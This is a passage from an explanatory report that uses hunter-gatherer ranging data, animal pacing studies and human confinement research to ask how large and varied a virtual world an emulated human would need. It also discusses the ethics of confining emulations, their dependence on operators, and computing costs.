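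The researchers attribute the difference to the foods each sex looks for. In theory, the distance an animal travels each day should be proportional to its energy needs divided by the density of its food. Hadza women dig up tubers, and two staple kinds average 5,200 and 63,000 kg per hectare. Men hunt hoofed animals, which amount to at most 50 kg per hectare, so they have to walk farther to find them. The researchers estimate that more than 95% of trips out of camp were for food, water or firewood. This suggests the Hadza walk mainly because they have to, though they may also enjoy it.

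They spend much of their time in a very small area. *Beyond the here and now* (Wood, Raichlen and colleagues, 2024) used the same GPS records and found that people were within 88 metres of the day's starting point, usually their own hearth, for half of the recorded time. The devices ran for about 11.5 hours a day, mostly in daylight. If people spent the remaining hours in camp, they were within 88 metres of the hearth for about three quarters of the day. But they spent 17% of the recorded time more than 2.1 km from the starting point, and one person went as far as 12.8 km.

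It is harder to say how much land people use in a year. The 2021 paper gives 578 km² as the average area that people from each camp walked over, but the unit must be wrong. All the walks in the study total roughly 21,000 km, so a 10-metre-wide strip along every one would cover only about 210 km².

*Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution* (Marlowe, 2005) gives a more useful estimate. Marlowe compiled data on 478 hunter-gatherer societies and selected those in warm climates that did not hunt on horseback, because they are the best guide to how earlier humans lived. He divided each society's territory by its number of bands, the groups that camp together. A typical society had 565 people in 3,905 km², living in bands of about 26, or about 22 bands with roughly 177 km² each.

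The median across these societies was 175 km², with a range of 22 to 4,500 km². These are minimum estimates, because the method assumes that neighbouring bands never use the same land, but they do. Women walked an average of 9.5 km a day in the eight societies with data for women, and men walked an average of 14.1 km in the six with data for men.

The median number of camp moves was seven a year, so most of these people were itinerant, but the moves account for very little of their walking. *The ecological and evolutionary energetics of hunter‐gatherer residential mobility* (Hamilton, Lobo and colleagues, 2016) reports that journeys from camp to camp averaged 158 km a year in one dataset and 174 km in another. Someone who walks 11 km a day covers about 4,000 km a year, so moving camp makes up about 4% of the total.

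No single range is natural for human beings. In *Nonlinear scaling of space use in human hunter-gatherers*, Hamilton, Milne and colleagues (2007) compared the territories of 339 hunter-gatherer societies and found that area rises with population to the power of about 0.76. A society with twice as many people would use about 1.7 times as much land, and so less land per person. Even among societies of the same size, territories differed about a hundredfold. People needed less land where they ate more fish and other aquatic food, and where the climate was warm and plants grew fast.

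### A human travel ratio

The daily-to-annual travel ratio that predicted pacing in carnivores can also be calculated for people. The ratios below were calculated for this report from the typical figures in Marlowe's paper, which does not include them.

| | Daily travel, females / males (km) | Home range (km²) | Perimeter as a circle (km) | Ratio, females / males |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-climate hunter-gatherers | 9.5 / 14.1 | 175 | 47 | 0.20 / 0.30 |
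| Chimpanzee | 3 / 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0.24 / 0.40 |
| Gorilla | 1.1 / 1.1 | 24.4 | 17.5 | 0.06 / 0.06 |
| Lion | 4.5 / 8 | 200 | 50 | 0.09 / 0.16 |
| African wild dog | 10 (both sexes) | 1,700 | 146 | 0.07 |

The human figure falls between the published values for the wolf (0.08) and the American mink (0.36). It is close to the chimpanzee's because people walk about three times as far in a day as chimpanzees do, but the perimeter of their range is nearly four times as long. Using Hadza walking distances and the same 175 km² range, the human figure would be 0.16 for women and 0.28 for men.

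These numbers are very rough. For someone who walks 11.8 km a day, midway between the averages for women and men, the ratio would be 0.71 in the smallest range in Marlowe's sample and 0.05 in the largest. If typical ranges are twice as large as his minimum estimate, the ratios in the first row fall to about 0.14 and 0.21.

Differences in how often researchers record positions could also distort the comparison with carnivores. Wood, Raichlen and colleagues found that a troop of olive baboons with GPS collars travelled 10.6 km a day, almost as far as adult Hadza and further than earlier studies of the species had reported. They think the frequent recording explains the higher figure.

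The count of camp moves is better evidence than the ratio, which only stands in for counts of this kind.

### Why the carnivore results cannot predict human welfare

Marlowe points out that in some ways hunter-gatherers resemble social carnivores more than they resemble other apes. Like African wild dogs, they travel far each day, have large home ranges and take food back to a shared base. Wild dogs do badly in zoos, where about 75% of the young fail to reach adulthood, according to Bandeli and colleagues. The resemblance suggests but does not show that people would also do badly in confinement.

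But the link between the ratio and pacing comes from a small sample of carnivores, mostly cats. Pomerantz and colleagues found a different pattern in primates, where species that travel further pace more. Gorillas have a low ratio and travel only about 1 km a day, so they should be prone to pacing if they follow the carnivore pattern but not if they follow the primate one. The two patterns also give different predictions for humans, who travel very far for a primate but have an unremarkable ratio. In hoofed mammals and parrots, ranging predicted nothing.

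Another problem with the regression is that it predicts time spent pacing, which nobody uses to measure human welfare. A person can be miserable in a small room without pacing.

Finally, the carnivore studies rely on each species having a typical way of life, and humans hardly have one. The ratio for the smallest range in Marlowe's sample is about 14 times the ratio for the largest. If people in both groups were content, the ratio could not be measuring a fixed human need. Studies of people in confinement are therefore a better guide, despite their faults.

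### What confinement takes away

Confined people usually lose several things at once. The table compares four settings that researchers have studied.

| Setting | Space | Company | Did people choose it? | Can they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic winter | A research station | A small, fixed group | Yes | Often not until winter ends |
| Mars500 simulation | 550 m³ for six men | Five crewmates | Yes | Only by quitting |
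| Solitary confinement | One cell | Very little | No | No |
| Pandemic lockdown | The home and its surroundings | Mostly the household | No | For permitted reasons |

All four settings are also monotonous. If people in one of them become depressed, the cause may be the small space or anything else in that setting's row.

#### Antarctic winters

People who spend the winter in Antarctica often sleep badly, think less clearly, feel low and quarrel with one another, a pattern researchers call winter-over syndrome. *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms*, a report on Japanese expeditions, cites an earlier study that found psychiatric disorders in 5.2% of expedition members during extended stays. That figure is hard to interpret without a rate for similar people who stayed at home. *It's just that uncertainty that eats away at people* explains that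 national programmes put winter staff through rigorous physical and psychological tests, so the rate would probably be higher among the general public.

Lack of space is only one of many possible causes. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* lists too little social variety, monotonous surroundings, confinement and lack of privacy among the main sources of stress. *Exercise in Isolation* adds loneliness, changes in food and physical activity, and lack of sunlight. Darkness may matter a good deal, since *Sleep Quality Changes during Overwintering at the German Antarctic Stations* cites evidence that a lack of natural light disturbs sleep and mood even in ordinary offices. Staff at the German stations also became less active as their stay went on and the sun disappeared, which could affect sleep.

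According to *During the Long Way to Mars*, several studies have found that the symptoms get worse after the midpoint of an expedition and ease towards the end. A shortage of space cannot by itself explain this recovery, because the station stays the same size throughout. The prospect of going home or the return of the sun might explain it.

An Antarctic station is surrounded by open space, but darkness and weather keep the staff from using it for much of the winter. They lack safe access to different places, which is not quite the same as lacking room.

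#### Simulated missions to Mars

The Mars500 project in Moscow confined people without the cold and danger of Antarctica, but in a much smaller space. Six men lived for 520 days in four connected modules with a total volume of 550 cubic metres. With ceilings 2.5 metres high, that would be 220 square metres of floor, about the size of a large house. An earlier pilot study confined six volunteers for 105 days.

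*Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* compares the pilot study with a similar Chinese experiment and reports that the pilot volunteers' self-rated stress, stress hormones and sleep patterns did not change. In the long study, all six men finished without major health problems, but they developed moderate insulin resistance in the second half. The same paper attributes this partly to weaker muscles and partly to isolation itself.

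The men were in good physical health, but not all of them felt well. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, had the men wear activity monitors and gave them weekly tests and questionnaires. One man reported symptoms of depression in most weeks, while two showed no sign of distress. All six lived in the same modules, so space alone cannot explain the difference. The crew also reported more conflicts with mission control than with each other, which suggests that taking orders from outside bothered them more than living at close quarters.

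Mars500 is the best evidence that some people can live in a small space for well over a year without serious harm, but it is weak evidence about how many can. Even if one in five volunteers were bound to drop out, a crew of six would all finish about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The crew were also healthy male volunteers who had work to do and knew when they would get out.

#### Solitary confinement

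Solitary confinement is the closest human equivalent to keeping laboratory animals in barren cages, and people who have been through it die sooner. *The body in isolation* cites a study of former prisoners in North Carolina, in which those who had been in solitary at some point from 2000 to 2015 were 24% more likely to die within a year of release than those who had not. In Denmark, people who had been in solitary also had higher mortality in the five years after release.

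Ordinary prisoners have also lost their freedom and live in a restricted space, so neither coercion nor imprisonment in general can explain the gap. Prisoners in solitary confinement mainly lose company, but they also have even less space and less to do. The loss of company is the most likely cause, given how much people depend on each other, but these studies cannot separate its effect from those of the other two.

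Prisons do not choose people for solitary at random either. Prisoners who break rules or are already ill may be more likely to end up there and to die after release. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed on whether mentally ill prisoners are more likely to be placed in such confinement and on whether it harms mental health. So the 24% can't be treated as the effect of solitary, let alone of a small cell.

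#### Lockdowns

The COVID-19 lockdowns confined far more people than any experiment could, and most were ordinary people who had not volunteered. Lockdowns are therefore a better guide than Antarctica or Mars500 to how the general public responds to confinement. But they are a poor test of the effects of limited space, because other things changed too. In Britain, for example, the rules restricted social contact, work, education and travel all at once, while people also feared for their health and income.

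Even comparing people in large and small homes would not solve the problem, because those with large homes tend to be richer and to have more secure jobs. A more informative study would compare people in similar homes under rules that differed only in how far they could walk. If a wider limit improved mood even when people met nobody, access to more places would be the likely reason.

### Does visiting more places make people happier?

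Phone tracking lets researchers study variety of movement without confining anyone. Heller and colleagues (2020) tracked people in New York and Miami for several months and regularly asked them how they felt. People reported more positive feelings on days when their movements were more varied. The researchers compared different days for the same person, so the result cannot simply reflect cheerful people going out more.

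The measure they used, roaming entropy, depends on how evenly someone's time is spread over different places. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the day spent in each place, the entropy H is:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Someone who stays at home all day scores 0. Someone who spends 21 hours at home and one hour in each of three other places scores about 0.51, and someone who spends six hours in each of four places scores 1.39. Distance isn't in the formula, so it counts only if a longer journey takes the person through more places. Four places in one neighbourhood can score as highly as four in different cities.

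The results fit the idea that people benefit from novelty, but there are other explanations. A person who wakes up in a good mood may be more inclined to go out. Days with more varied movement are also more likely to include friends, exercise or time off work. To rule these out, researchers would have to send people to new places on randomly chosen days while keeping their companions and the amount of walking the same.

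In *Improving Hippocampal Memory Through the Experience of a Rich Minecraft Environment*, people played a video game in which they could explore a large landscape or build things. Those who explored more widely improved more on a memory test, but the total distance they travelled made no difference. In carnivores, too, the distance a species travels each day mattered less to its welfare in captivity than how it uses its range. The memory result doesn't show that exploring improves mood. People also chose how widely to explore, so exploring may not have caused the improvement in memory.

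*Individual differences in experiential diversity shape event segmentation granularity* reports that people in Britain who had led less varied lives over the previous 30 days noticed fewer boundaries between events. The researchers collected the data as lockdown rules were easing and caution that stress from the long restrictions may have amplified the effect.

### The objection from settled life

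The simplest argument against a human need to roam is that people stopped roaming. Farmers have lived in permanent villages for thousands of years, and some hunter-gatherers settled too. About a quarter of the societies in Marlowe's full sample were sedentary, most of them on the Pacific coast of North America, where people could catch and preserve large numbers of salmon. Hamilton, Lobo and colleagues also report that hunter-gatherers often settle where food is plentiful and predictable. They describe moving camp as very demanding and say people do it because nearby food runs out.

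If people had a strong drive to relocate, we would expect them to keep moving when they no longer needed to. Polar bears in zoos still pace even though keepers feed them. But people who stopped moving camp once they had enough fish seem more like animals that travel only as far as they must.

People who settle down do not necessarily walk less. In an Old Order Amish farming community in Canada, women took 14,196 steps a day and men 18,425, compared with 10,888 and 18,476 among the Hadza, according to Wood and colleagues. City life has reduced walking much more. In Pretoria, South Africa, women covered 2.9 km a day and men 3.9 km. Walking less is bad for people's health, but a treadmill could make up for that and takes up hardly any room.

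Some people go further and choose very narrow surroundings, such as monks and nuns in enclosed orders, who may spend decades in one group of buildings. They show that people can value a life in such a small space. But they are a tiny, self-selected minority with company, a routine and a strong sense of purpose, and most people would not want to live this way.

The history of settlement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people may adopt a way of life that makes them less happy if it feeds more children or protects them from enemies. The settled salmon fishers often fought wars, and some kept slaves. Nobody measured how they or their mobile neighbours felt.

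Another reply is that settled people are not confined. Villagers go to market, visit relatives, make pilgrimages and sometimes move away for good. Many people who can afford it travel for pleasure, which suggests that people still like new places when they don't have to look for food. The Hadza also move to visit friends and family and to let social tensions cool, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology. Someone locked in a building with a person they cannot stand can't move away to ease the tension, however large the building is.

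This reply is convincing, but it replaces the claim that people need to use 175 km² a year with the claim that they need variety, other people and the freedom to leave. A villager who rarely goes more than 10 km from home may still care a great deal about being able to go farther. Tracking studies can't measure this, because GPS devices record only the trips people make.

An experiment modelled on the one with two tigers and a door could test how control and space affect people in confinement. Two crews could live in identical habitats, each with a garden behind a door, and the first crew would decide when both doors opened. If the second crew felt worse, lack of control would be the likely reason. A third crew, with a much larger habitat but no garden, would help to show whether extra room makes up for having nowhere else to go.

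## How large a virtual world would an emulated human need?

An emulated human might seem to need a virtual world as large as the land that hunter-gatherers use. The argument for this starts from zoo animals:

1. Species that roam widely in the wild suffer in confinement.
2. Human beings are such a species.
3. An emulated human would have the same motives and feelings as the original person.
4. A small virtual world would confine an emulated human in the same sense that an enclosure confines a roaming animal.
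5. An emulated human therefore needs a world about as large as its ancestors' home range.

Each of the four premises has some support, but none is secure. The weakest part of the argument is the step from the premises to the conclusion, because animals that roam widely in the wild may suffer in enclosures because they lack something other than space.

### Do roaming species suffer, and are people one of them?

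The premise about roaming species is too broad, because ranging predicted pacing in carnivores but had no detectable effect in hoofed mammals or parrots. The evidence supports a narrower premise, that some roaming species probably suffer in typical enclosures.

Humans only partly fit the description of a roaming species, since some hunter-gatherers settled where food was plentiful. Confined people often suffer, but they have usually lost other things besides space.

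### Would an emulation want what the person wanted?

An emulated human would have the original person's motives almost by definition. If the person would have longed to go outdoors but the emulation never tried to, the emulation would not be behaving as that person's brain would. The definition doesn't establish whether the emulation would feel anything.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for how people should treat virtual animals. According to Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, his rule is that emulations "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence". Scientists may not pinch an emulated rat's tail without good reason if they may not do so to a real rat. Sandberg's example of countervailing evidence is electrical activity in the model that looks nothing like the activity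 in the real animal's brain. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes him applying the same assumption to any emulated system.

The principle is a rule for acting under uncertainty, so it provides no evidence that emulations have feelings. It makes sense because wasting some computing on a pleasant world for a model that feels nothing is a much smaller mistake than putting one that does feel in a dismal world, which could mean years of misery. But the principle doesn't determine how much space an emulated human needs. The rule is to treat the emulation as one would treat the person, and nobody knows how much space a person needs.

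Some philosophers deny that a computer model could feel anything. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) describes Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness may depend on the particular way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, a model that copied only the pattern of connections between neurons might complain about its small world without feeling any distress.

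Motives also depend on the body. Hunger, for example, begins partly with chemical signals from the rest of the body, which designers could leave out. The Hadza leave camp mostly to get food, water and firewood, so an emulated human that never felt hungry would lose the main reason people have had for walking long distances. It would keep any inborn urge to explore that resides in the brain.

### Is a small virtual world like a cage?

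In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for brain emulation through the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. They divided an emulation system into a model of the brain, a model of the body and a simulation of the surroundings. They thought a human emulation would need all three in the long run, because people deprived of sensation or movement seem to develop mental problems within days.

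The roadmap distinguishes adequate surroundings, which give the brain enough input to function and let researchers check that it works, from convincing surroundings, which are hard or impossible to tell from reality. Video games of the time were probably adequate for testing, though they supplied only sight and sound. A person might adapt to such a world, but Sandberg and Bostrom expected it to feel confining or lack stimulation.

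They worried about how rich a world is, and hardly about its area. Journalists' reports of Sandberg's later views have the same emphasis. Ars Technica lists a "blindingly monotonous environment" among the problems he considers. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report of one of his talks, mentions that online virtual worlds like Second Life might prove too boring and need scaling up. Scaling up could mean adding land, but it could also mean adding smells, weather or people.

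Unlike a zoo enclosure, a virtual world can be small without confining its resident. For example, an emulated person could live in a one-room flat whose door opens each morning onto whichever town they choose. The computer would never have to simulate more than a few streets at once, but the resident would not be confined. If the door never opened, the flat would be much more like a cell. It is therefore plausible to compare a small virtual world to an enclosure only when the resident has nowhere else to go.

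#### Dependence on the operator

An emulated human would also depend on other people more than almost any adult does. Chomanski uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one person is vulnerable to another if they lack something they need to flourish, can get it only from the other person, and the other person is free to withhold it. An emulated human would be vulnerable in this way to whoever ran the computer. The operator could close half of the virtual world overnight, or erase the emulation. Chomanski compares this to a small child's dependence, except that it might last for the emulation's whole existence.

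Chomanski illustrates the problem with a genie that offers a man called Balthasar a child with a hidden device in its body. The device would let Balthasar change the child's moods and personality, or kill it, by remote control. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone in his world reliably acts justly, but not if people there enjoy making others suffer. In the real world, whether it is acceptable to create an emulated human would depend on what restrains the people who run it.

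Vulnerability comes in degrees, so institutions could reduce it. Chomanski favours several competing institutions over one central authority, because a person who can get what they need from many independent providers is less vulnerable to any one of them. This would help an emulated human only if they could move to another provider. An operator that controls the computer can prevent this, so residents would need a right to transfer that someone other than the operator enforces.

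#### The case of Emma

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a fictional emulation called Emma. A company builds her from brain scans of thousands of volunteers and keeps her in a secure virtual environment, where it tests her and alters her goals until it considers her safe. Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her, including confinement. Emma would prefer to leave, but security measures stop every attempt. Like an innocent prisoner, she is unfree even when she is not trying to escape.

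This objection applies however large Emma's world is. If the company gave her a whole continent but locked the exit, it would still be holding an innocent person captive, though the larger world might make her captivity more bearable.

The company could reply that an emulation might be dangerous. Bradley and Saad consider this defence of destroying unsafe versions of Emma, and answer that the company can hardly claim self-defence against a danger it chose to create. Their answer partly applies to confinement too. But temporary confinement is much easier to justify than killing, as quarantine shows, so a locked world might be acceptable for a short period of testing but not as a permanent home.

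### Why the conclusion does not follow

If all four premises are true, a small, closed world is bad for an emulated human. It doesn't follow that a world of 175 km², the median range of a hunter-gatherer band in a warm climate, would be good for it. That conclusion also requires the premise that confinement harms roaming animals by leaving them too little ground to cover.

The carnivore studies are the main support for the argument, but they count against this further premise, because the travel ratio predicted pacing much better than either daily travel or home range did. Bandeli and colleagues suspect that captive carnivores mainly lack control, novelty and cognitive challenge. If they are right, a programmer could provide these in a much smaller world. Anyone who wants to derive a minimum area from their study needs evidence that area is what matters. The study offers little such evidence,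 though it does not show that space is useless.

The conclusion is also too vague to guide a designer. The ranges in Marlowe's sample run from 22 to 4,500 km², so the largest "ancestral" world would be about 200 times the size of the smallest.

Even a full-scale range might not stay interesting. Suppose the resident walks 11.8 km a day and sees clearly a strip of land 100 metres wide. Without retracing its steps, it would see 1.18 km² a day and all 175 km² in 148 days. Real hunter-gatherer country stays new for longer because seasons, animals and neighbours change. A fixed copy would be familiar within half a year, and an emulated human might live there for centuries. If it ran at ten times normal speed, it would experience ten years in the same surroundings for each calendar year.

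### What would a large world cost?

The roadmap estimates that simulating convincing surroundings for all the senses would take several hundred trillion calculations a second, which it calls a minuscule fraction of what the brain model needs. The table uses 500 trillion (5 × 10¹⁴) for the surroundings and compares it with the roadmap's estimates for three kinds of brain model.

| What the brain model represents | Calculations per second | Surroundings as a share of the brain model |
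|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50% |
| Individual neurons firing | 10¹⁸ | 0.05% |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 0.000005% |

Simulating the surroundings would take a "minuscule" share of the computing if an emulation has to represent individual neurons, but a large share if groups of neurons turned out to be enough.

The roadmap doesn't estimate how much computation each square kilometre would need. With sensible programming, each need not add much, because the computer has to work out only what the resident can perceive at the moment. Simulating everything would take far more. For example, calculating every vibration of the air in a room measuring 2 metres in each direction takes up to 16 trillion calculations a second, or 2 trillion per cubic metre. Doing the same for 175 km² of land, up to a height of 10 metres, would take 3.5 × 10²¹ a second, which is 3,500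 times as many as the model of individual neurons needs. Methods that trace only the sounds on their way to the listener should avoid most of this computation.

Virtual land also needs little storage. A 175 km² landscape described at 10 bytes per square centimetre would take up 17.5 terabytes, while the roadmap's estimate for a model of individual neurons is 8,000 terabytes.

A second emulated human would need as much computing as the first, and far more than their surroundings would. If the emulation modelled individual neurons, one companion would take about as much computing as 2,000 sets of surroundings. An operator trying to save money would therefore have good reason to offer a vast landscape with nobody else in it. Given how badly people seem to do alone, this could be the worst choice.

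Simulated characters would need less computing power, but they raise a moral problem. *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2019) points out that a world made for one person's happiness might contain many other minds. Characters that follow a few simple rules probably feel nothing, but more convincing ones might suffer from the resident's actions, or from boredom while the resident is elsewhere. Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose giving the resident an extra sense that detects suffering in the characters it interacts with, but acknowledge that this would not help characters that suffer for other reasons. The animals in a faithful ancestral landscape would raise the same problem, since by Sandberg's principle an accurately emulated antelope deserves the same treatment as a real one.

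### Five ways to design the world

| Design | What it would offer | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landscape as large as an ancestral range | Room, and novelty for a while | Filling it with things worth finding | Little evidence that people need the area |
| A few small regions that change, with free movement between them | Control and novelty | Continual redesign | Change may destroy places the resident loves |
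| Terrain generated without limit | Room and some novelty | Very little | It may be monotonous and empty |
| Access to the physical world | Other people, and actions with real effects | Equipment, and running at normal speed | The operator can cut the connection |
| Removing the urge to roam | Relief from a frustrated desire | Research that nobody has done | It alters the person to suit the world |

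Regions that change come closest to what Bandeli and colleagues recommend for carnivores. But if the operator decides when they change, the resident gets novelty without control. People also get attached to places. The Hadza stay close to their own hearths for much of the day, even though they could walk anywhere. It might be sensible to keep one region as a permanent home and let the resident decide when to replace the others.

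Unlimited terrain is easy to provide because a program can build each new area from a set of rules as the resident approaches. But the resident would eventually stop finding new kinds of terrain if the program could make only a limited number. Suppose the program can make 50 kinds of region and picks one at random each time. A resident that moved seven times a year, like a typical hunter-gatherer band, would meet half of the kinds in about five years and all of them in about 32.

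Access to the physical world could be as simple as a video call. The roadmap describes the virtual world as the most convenient place for contact with the outside, and it also describes emulations controlling a robot or a biological body from a computer elsewhere. Either would let emulated people keep their friends and take part in events that matter to others. Speed would be a problem, though, because a friend's ten-minute visit would seem to last one minute to an emulation running at a tenth of normal speed.

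If the urge to roam were removed, the size of the world would no longer matter. Sandberg suggested to Ars Technica that virtual painkillers might work better than real ones, because programmers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain. The urge to roam would be harder to leave out, because nobody knows where in the brain it lies or what else would change with it. Bradley and Saad's strongest objection to such a change is that it would be brainwashing. The company in their story deletes any belief or goal that gets in its way, and they argue that later consent means little if the company has shaped the mind that gives it. A resident who asked for the change, with other options open, would be more like a person who takes medicine for restlessness.

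### Would travel without walking be enough?

In a virtual world, somebody could go from a mountain to a beach by opening a door. The evidence gives little reason to think that residents who travelled this way would miss out by not covering the ground in between. For example, the measure that linked varied movement to good moods in New York and Miami counts an hour on a beach the same whether a person walked there or stepped through a door.

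The journey may still matter because a person on foot has to choose a route, learn the terrain and deal with whatever turns up, and a door straight to the destination removes all of this. A world with both walking routes and doors would let residents explore near home on foot and jump to distant places, roughly as people with access to trains already do.

Walking also improves people's mood and health, but in an emulation these effects would depend on the simulated body. The roadmap suggests that a simple model of blood oxygen might be enough to link exertion to the state of the brain. Nobody knows whether this would reproduce the pleasure of a long walk.

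A new emulation might not be able to walk. The spinal cord holds some of the body's learned control of movement, so a copy of the brain alone would have to adapt to an unfamiliar cord. The roadmap warns that this could take subjective months, during which the simulated body would be essentially paralysed. Doors that open on request would help the emulation much more during that time than open country would.

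### Memories of a freer life

An emulation copied from an adult would remember the physical world. If captivity is frustrating because captives compare it with what they remember, the emulation's virtual world should be judged against the original person's life, regardless of how hunter-gatherers lived. Someone who walked 3 km a day in Pretoria and visited the coast once a year might miss their street, their friends and the sea, none of which a large virtual savanna would replace.

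The ancestral range would matter more if people had an inborn drive to roam that didn't depend on their memories. But then people who have always lived in towns should also miss having room to roam, and it is hard to see why an emulation should need more land than the person it was copied from did.

Erasing the memories, or hiding the fact that the world is virtual, would deceive the resident. Bradley and Saad count deception among the wrongs done to Emma, whom the company repeatedly tricks into believing she has escaped. A deceived resident also couldn't ask for what it lacked, because it wouldn't know that anyone could provide it.

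### Comfort without the right to leave

Suppose an emulated human has friends, variety and interesting work, and feels content, but cannot leave. If welfare means how someone feels, its welfare is good. Bradley and Saad's argument implies that the operator might still wrong it. They argue that giving Emma enough pleasure might reduce the harm to her but would not cancel the wrong. They use an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which having supported a colleague's pay rise does not entitle anyone to punch her, even if the rise did her more good than the punch did harm. They also doubt that companies would pay to compensate emulations with pleasure, since most shoppers prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that lived well.

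The pay-rise example is persuasive partly because the colleague never agreed to the exchange. A person might knowingly agree to live as an emulation in a closed world, as some people join enclosed religious orders. But the emulation is the one that has to live there, and it may change its mind. Unlike a nun, it could not then leave, so consent given before the copying seems too weak to justify permanent confinement, even in a very pleasant world.

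It is unclear what leaving would mean for a mind that exists only on a computer. It might move to another operator's world, or work in the physical world through a robot. In the worst case, it could only ask the operator to switch it off, which would leave it little freer than if it had no way out. A designer would do better to decide where residents could go before deciding how many square kilometres to provide.

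### How close is brain emulation?

Nobody can yet build an emulated human. Bradley and Saad call progress towards detailed emulations of the human brain modest, though they also describe recent advances as impressive and not widely known. They think such emulations may be decades away, if they are feasible at all. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives a more optimistic forecast, that a human brain will plausibly run on a computer, with a virtual body, within the next few decades but not the next few years.

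Two separate problems stand in the way of whole brain emulation, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo based mainly on a 2025 report on the state of the field. Researchers have to scan a brain to record which neurons connect to which and how strongly. They also have to discover the rules by which neurons compute and change over time, because even a perfect scan would be useless without them.

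Scanning has improved quickly but is still far from the scale of a human brain. Asimov Press describes PATHFINDER, a Google Research tool that checks the tracing of neurons in about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, checking a human brain, which has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, would take two million years. Running many copies at once would shorten this, but the tool would also have to become much faster or cheaper.

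Work on small animals is further along. By 2008 researchers had joined simulated nervous systems to simulated bodies of lampreys, stick insects and a nematode worm. Researchers have since mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and built virtual flies that walk and fly. A virtual fly can walk well without being an emulation, because a program trained to move its legs can produce the same gait without copying any fly's brain. A faithful copy would let researchers check whether an emulated animal uses space as the real one does, but it could tell us only a little about the needs of a person.

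### How could anyone test whether a world is good enough?

Studies of ordinary people could provide some evidence before any emulation exists. Researchers could give some members of Antarctic winter crews a large landscape in virtual reality and others a few varied rooms, with the same company in both. If the landscape did no more for mood or sleep than the rooms, that would be a reason to doubt the value of a large virtual area. The test would be imperfect, because the crews' bodies would still be in the station.

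Emulations would allow a much better experiment, since researchers could start several copies of the same person in different worlds. Two copies could live in worlds of 1 km² and two in worlds of 175 km², with one copy in each pair free to leave. If the copies in the larger worlds did better whether or not they could leave, area would matter in itself. If they did better only when they could not leave, space would partly substitute for the freedom to leave. The experiment would remove the differences in upbringing and temperament that complicate zoo studies, but it would have to be repeated with copies of many people. It would also lock up half its subjects, so it could be acceptable only if the copies agreed to it and could stop it at any time.

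The operator could learn much without locking residents in. An observer could record how much of the land they use and whether they keep returning to the edge of their world, as the lionesses in London paced along their fence. People may value places they seldom visit, so the operator could test whether residents value the unused land by offering to exchange it for something else, such as a new region or more time in contact with the physical world. If residents readily gave up 100 km² for an extra hour a day with friends outside, that would show that they valued the extra hour more than the land.

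Reports of contentment would need more care. A resident that depends on the operator for everything may be afraid to complain, and an operator could alter its mood before anyone asked. Independent inspectors would therefore need access to the resident and to a record of every change made to its mind. They should not be reassured by a lack of pacing, since some confined animals become inactive instead. They should also ask open questions, because Bradley and Saad warn that emulations might suffer in ways no human has experienced.

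The observations would have to continue for years of the resident's own time, because almost any new world is interesting at first. It would be a good sign if residents who were free to leave went out, came back and kept starting new projects at home. If most left and stayed away, the inspectors should ask why before the operator added more land.
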